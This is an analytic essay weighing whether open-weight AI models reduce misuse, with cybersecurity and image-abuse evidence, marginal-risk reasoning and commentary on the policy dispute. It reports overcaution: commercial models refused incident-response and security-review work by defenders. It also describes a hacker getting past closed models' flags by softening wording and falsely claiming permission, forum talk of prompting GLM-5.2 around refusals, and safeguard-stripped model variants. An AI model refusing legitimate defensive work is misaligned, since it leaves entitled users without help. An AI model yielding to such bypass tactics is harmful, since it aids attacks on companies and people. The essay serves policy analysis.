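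The argument that openness reduces misuse comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The programmer Eric Raymond summarized it in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Applied to AI models, the argument assumes that outsiders find flaws the developer missed, the community repairs them, people adopt the repaired versions, and defenders gain more from this than attackers do. If people find a flaw but nobody repairs it, more attackers know about it and nobody is safer.

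### Finding flaws and repairing them

The evidence for the first premise is good. Outsiders working with open weights discovered that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and others showed that TAR and RepNoise were weaker than their developers had reported. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Z.ai's cooperation. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

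But publishing something doesn't mean that anyone examines it properly. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) relays a report that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July, probably because people had searched the code with AI tools. Linux has been public since 1991 and is among the most closely read programs, so some of those flaws had presumably been in the public code for years. Models are harder to inspect than code because their weights contain no readable rule for when to refuse, whereas a programmer can recognise a missing check in a few lines of C.

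The comparison with software begins to fail when a safeguard needs repair. Programmers can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, then confirm the fix by rerunning the test that failed. Repairing a model's safeguard requires training the model again, and modest attacks defeated most of the published defences against tampering.

Still, outsiders have published strengthened models. Hossain and colleagues attacked five defended versions of Llama that other researchers had released, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models. Evidence that many people use such versions for ordinary work is much harder to find, whereas altered models with weaker safeguards have tens of millions of recorded downloads. One likely reason is that strengthening a model can make it less capable. The released TAR model had lost much of the ordinary Llama model's general ability, and few people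 would accept that loss for protection against an attack they don't intend to carry out.

### Patches and old copies

A software patch protects the people who install it, but they often do so late. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* studies attacks on flaws that already have a fix, and reports a median of 19 days between a fix for Firefox and the release that delivers it to users. During those days, an attacker can read the fix in the public code and work out the flaw. Firefox is close to the best case because it downloads updates automatically. Companies typically need many weeks or months to repair their systems, though each patched computer leaves attackers with one fewer target.

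With deliberate misuse of a model, the person who would have to install the repair is the person it is meant to stop. Let $V$ be the set of versions in circulation, and $M(v)$ the help that version $v$ gives with some harmful task. Someone who wants to do harm will look for the most helpful version, so the relevant quantity is

$$M^* = \max_{v \in V} M(v).$$

Adding a safer version to $V$ cannot lower this maximum, even if nearly everyone else switches to it, but adding a version with its safeguards stripped can raise the maximum. The community's repairs therefore don't cancel out its alterations, because misusers choose the altered versions while honest users choose the repaired ones.

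Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image model it released in late 2022. People who disliked the change kept using and modifying version 1.5, which they already had. The filter may well have reduced unwanted sexual images for people who switched to the new version, but anyone who wanted to make such images could still use version 1.5.

The maximum describes a determined misuser. A casual one may use whichever version comes first in a search, so a better default could help. Patches also work well when the user is the person at risk. The paint manufacturer doesn't want its chemistry assistant to answer questions about poisons, so it would gladly install a version whose refusals survive training on letters about primer. If an auditor found a backdoor in a popular model, honest companies would replace their copies as fast as they could. The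 many-eyes argument is therefore fairly strong for accidents and for sabotage by whoever trained the model, but weak for misuse by the person running it.

### Releases that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI could undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 because every user reached the model through OpenAI's servers. If gpt-oss-120b had a comparable fault, the faulty copies would stay on people's computers even after OpenAI published a corrected version. This might not matter much for sycophancy, since most people who learned that their model flattered them would want a better one, but it matters a great deal for a dangerous ability.

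Mistakes can do more damage when a developer cannot withdraw a model. Suppose a developer believes there is a 5% chance that its model will help criminals do \$10 million of damage a month. If it hosts the model and can withdraw it after one month, the expected damage is \$500,000. If it publishes the weights and criminals use them for two years before something better replaces them, the expected damage is 24 times as much, or \$12 million. The developer therefore needs either much larger benefits or much better evidence to justify publishing the weights.

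According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, and withdraw the model. AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit, because people can depend on an open model that no provider can change or retire. Researchers, for example, need the same weights to repeat an experiment a year later.

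### Which side gains more

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's engineers first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The engineers then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, without sending any attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

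Ng reports a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026). Ng's team asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for weaknesses in OpenWorker, an open-source agent the team had built. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools both refused to complete the review, one of them offering instead to continue with a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng writes that this gave the team more confidence in its software, but doesn't mention any particular flaw that the open models found.

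Both cases show that blunt refusals hurt defenders, but not that open weights reduce misuse. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to understand the break-in after it happened, and the example doesn't show how many break-ins the same model has made possible. A closed provider could also solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman advises security teams to apply for OpenAI's vetted access before they need it. Vetted access would not have kept Hugging Face's credentials on its own systems, and it may not reach enough people. ORF Middle East, a think tank, puts the number of organisations approved for the most cyber-capable American models at a few hundred, and points out that no one can list in advance who will be attacked next.

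Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same class of tools that attackers can get. This is plausible where attackers already have such tools. Where they don't, an open release gives the tools to both sides at the same time, and attackers may be able to act sooner because they can use a new exploit immediately, while defenders who find the same flaw have to fix it, release the fix and wait for customers to install it. Defenders can also benefit a lot from a powerful model without open weights, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. The added benefit of openness goes to defenders who are left out of vetted access, such as small companies and volunteers who maintain free software. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used this argument to justify GLM-5.3.

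### A shrinking head start

The lag between closed and open models affects how long defenders can use a restricted model before attackers get an equivalent. AISI measured this lag in July 2026 with two kinds of test. On 70 short computer security tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. The second kind of test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

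AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from a smaller set of tests. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The figures don't show whether open models will keep pace with the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. Later evidence is mixed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 took full control in none of 41 exploit tasks when the American and British institutes tested it in July, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 built almost as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test.

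A rough calculation shows why a few months matter. Suppose a software company needs 30 days to find a flaw using a restricted model and write a fix, 19 days to release it, and another 90 for its customers to install it, for a total of 139 days. If open models lag restricted ones by six months, or about 183 days, most customers have the fix before an open model can find the flaw. If the lag is four months, or 122 days, attackers have 17 days while customers are still exposed. Faster patching or a longer lag would close this gap, but open-weight developers have no commercial reason to wait.

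Open models also make long searches cheaper. AISI estimates that one full attempt on the simulated network cost about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but a user could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The lower price helps both a volunteer checking a small program and a criminal trying thousands of companies.

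### Marginal risk in 2024 and in 2026

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, gave the idea of marginal risk its present form. They asked anyone who warned of a danger from open models to name the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, show what open models add, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions and uncertainty. Many studies at the time had not compared the risk with and without open models. A model that explains how to grow a bacterium, for instance, adds little risk if a library book explains it as well.

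They examined two cases. They saw no evidence that open models had yet added to the risk from automated discovery of software flaws, but they judged that open models added considerably to the risk of people making sexual images of real people without consent.

The US government reasoned similarly. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It left open the possibility of later restrictions and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

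Both judgements were reasonable in 2024, and the method is still sound, but the facts about computer security have changed. Open models can now carry out long parts of an attack and build working exploits. The baseline has also changed, because criminals can use closed models too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker often gave only vague instructions and let the model find the weak points, write the exploit and collect the data. Over more than 1,000 sessions, the two models together flagged ten violations of their rules. Each time, the hacker got past the flag by using less aggressive wording and claiming to have permission.

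An open-weight model of the same ability would have helped an attacker like this very little, because the hacker already had a capable model that almost never refused. Uren thinks someone could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on a home computer, without the risk of losing an account. This is a real but modest advantage.

The marginal risk is different for a model as capable as GLM-5.3. Ordinary criminals could not rent Mythos Preview by claiming to have permission, because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. An open release adds the most risk when it matches a closed model that its developer has kept from the public, and the least when the nearest closed equivalent is on sale with weak safeguards. The marginal risk also depends on how well closed companies screen their customers. If Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped the hacker in Addis Ababa, an equally capable open model would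 have added more risk.

### Recorded misuse

The clearest evidence that openness increases misuse comes from image models. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, found that users of one dark web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law. Offenders favoured openly available image models, which they could adapt to produce such material and run offline, where no provider could see the requests or close an account.

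Outsiders found the problem and developers produced safer versions, as in the many-eyes argument, but the people making the images had no reason to adopt them. Defenders also gain little, because another image generator doesn't help much when someone has already used a child's photograph. Offenders need no further skill or equipment to cause harm, since creating the image is itself the crime. The IWF's count covers one forum and can't show how many of the images would have existed without open models. But hosted services can block such requests, and the offenders' preference for offline tools suggests that blocking makes a difference.

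The record is thinner for language models. In 2023, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing fraudulent emails. Its seller said it was built on the open-weight model GPT-J. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could prompt it to get around its refusals. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks was still poor because few criminals have the skill to use the models at scale. Several of the other experts in the article work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, and Baker's remark is more convincing because it runs against that commercial interest.

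In August 2026, Axios reported a finding by the security company Dream that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios does not name the model the agents ran on, so the report does not show whether its weights were open. An agent is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and open-source agents can run on closed models.

### What silence about GLM-5.3 shows

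On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes this passage and partly reconsiders it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarised the original post as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. However, Lambert's claim was about visible change in the world, not about whether investigators had identified the tool used in an attack.

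Missing attribution is weak evidence because investigators can rarely identify the tool. When a criminal uses a hosted model, the provider has a record of the requests and may publish what it finds. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points to two such reports from Anthropic, one about an espionage campaign that attackers ran largely through AI. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server leaves no record with Z.ai or anyone else. The hacker Uren describes used closed models, but even then the details came from a compromised computer where the hacker had left the working files and edited a résumé. A more careful criminal with a local model would leave much less evidence.

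Suppose that criminals carry out $n$ serious attacks with an open-weight model and that investigators publicly trace each one to the model with probability $q$. If the cases are independent, the chance that none is publicly traced is $(1-q)^n$. With 30 attacks and a 2% chance of tracing each, that chance is 55%, so the absence of traced cases would do little to distinguish 30 attacks from none. If the chance of tracing each attack were 20%, the chance of tracing none would be about 0.1%, and the absence of traced cases would be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than 30 attacks. Nobody knows $q$ for locally run models, but there are good reasons to think it is low. It is even lower in the first weeks, because investigations take months.

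The same bias distorts comparisons between open and closed models. If providers report misuse of hosted models and nobody can report misuse of local ones, a list of known incidents will make closed models look worse. Investigators could improve the record by publishing which model files they find on seized computers.

Lambert's original observation is better evidence than Blanco's version. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down power grids or empty banks, everyone would have noticed, even without knowing which tool they had used. A month without such attacks is therefore evidence against the prediction that a freely available Mythos would cause an immediate disaster, which is how the podcaster Rob Wiblin described criminals getting hold of it. It is much weaker evidence against Anthropic's statement in April that the consequences "could be severe", because that statement gave no date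 or measure of severity.

Later in October, software makers disclosed a series of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft. On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier post but admitted to being nervous about it, and said "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for the expensive changes that software companies now face. Lambert also stressed that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI, a research group, had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. These events can't settle the argument either, because closed models also find flaws and nobody has shown which models, if any, the suspected thieves used.

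### The dispute over open weights

Most of the people who argue about this in public have money or reputation at stake. Ng accuses the leading closed companies of stoking fear so that regulators will hold back their competitors. He also builds products that work with any model, which are worth more when good models are free. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips needed to run them. Lambert has worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its own. Z.ai also has a commercial motive. Its product director, Zixuan Li, said in 2025 that, for the moment, people would not use its models unless they were open.

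On the other side, Brockman warned in an August 2026 post that a coming open-weight model would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identifies it as GLM-5.3 from a link in the post. Much of the post recommends OpenAI's security products. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, favours a cautious approach to open models. Fasano and colleagues present Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as the better example.

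These interests are a reason to check the claims, but an interested party can still be right, and some of the claims go against the speaker's interest. OpenAI itself released gpt-oss, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Ng agrees that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. Lambert granted as early as April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that the danger to computer systems was far more tangible than earlier worries about open models.

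Brockman and Ng both expect AI to help defenders a great deal. Brockman reports that a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 weaknesses in his own website in about 15 minutes, then repaired them within about an hour. They disagree about who should get the strongest tools first. Brockman wants approved defenders to have a head start, while Ng trusts neither the companies' lists of approved defenders nor their refusals. Who should get access first depends on facts that differ from model to model, including how many defenders a list leaves out and how long it takes criminals to get an equivalent tool.

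People with less commercial interest in the question also disagree. AISI grants that open weights have real benefits but considers the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous abilities. Experts who spoke to Axios for *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected open models to be able to repeat the attack on Hugging Face within months. Uren expects the same but opposes a ban on foreign open-weight models, and thinks dangerous models can't be kept from criminals. Uren thinks governments should instead focus on securing their own systems and those of private companies.

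*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine predictions, which are more useful than a general warning because later events could prove them false.

Governments have begun to act for reasons that have little to do with evidence of misuse. In July 2026, American officials threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and accused Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, of distilling American models, or training on their outputs without permission. This complaint is about intellectual property and would apply equally to a harmless model. Uren also cites a single anonymous source close to the Trump administration, who said that the leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five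 months. China's government was reportedly considering export controls on its own companies' models, and Uren suspects that it is uneasy about powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

### Reasons for openness besides misuse

Much of the case for open weights doesn't depend on whether they reduce misuse. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricted access leaves control of AI with a few companies and reduces transparency and competition. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and a university can study the model's weights without asking permission.

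A government might reasonably accept some additional fraud or hacking for the sake of these benefits, much as it accepts some crime for the sake of private correspondence, but it should still count the misuse as a harm. A new scientific result from an open model doesn't show that the model has prevented any crime. Even if criminals are proven to use a model, publishing it may not have been a mistake, because the benefits might outweigh the harm.

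The Stimson Center's article also argues that governments and companies spend heavily on restricting access and too little on helping society withstand attacks. This point about misuse applies whichever side is right about future releases. Criminals can already download GLM-5.3, so a hospital that repairs its systems is safer even if no developer publishes a stronger model.
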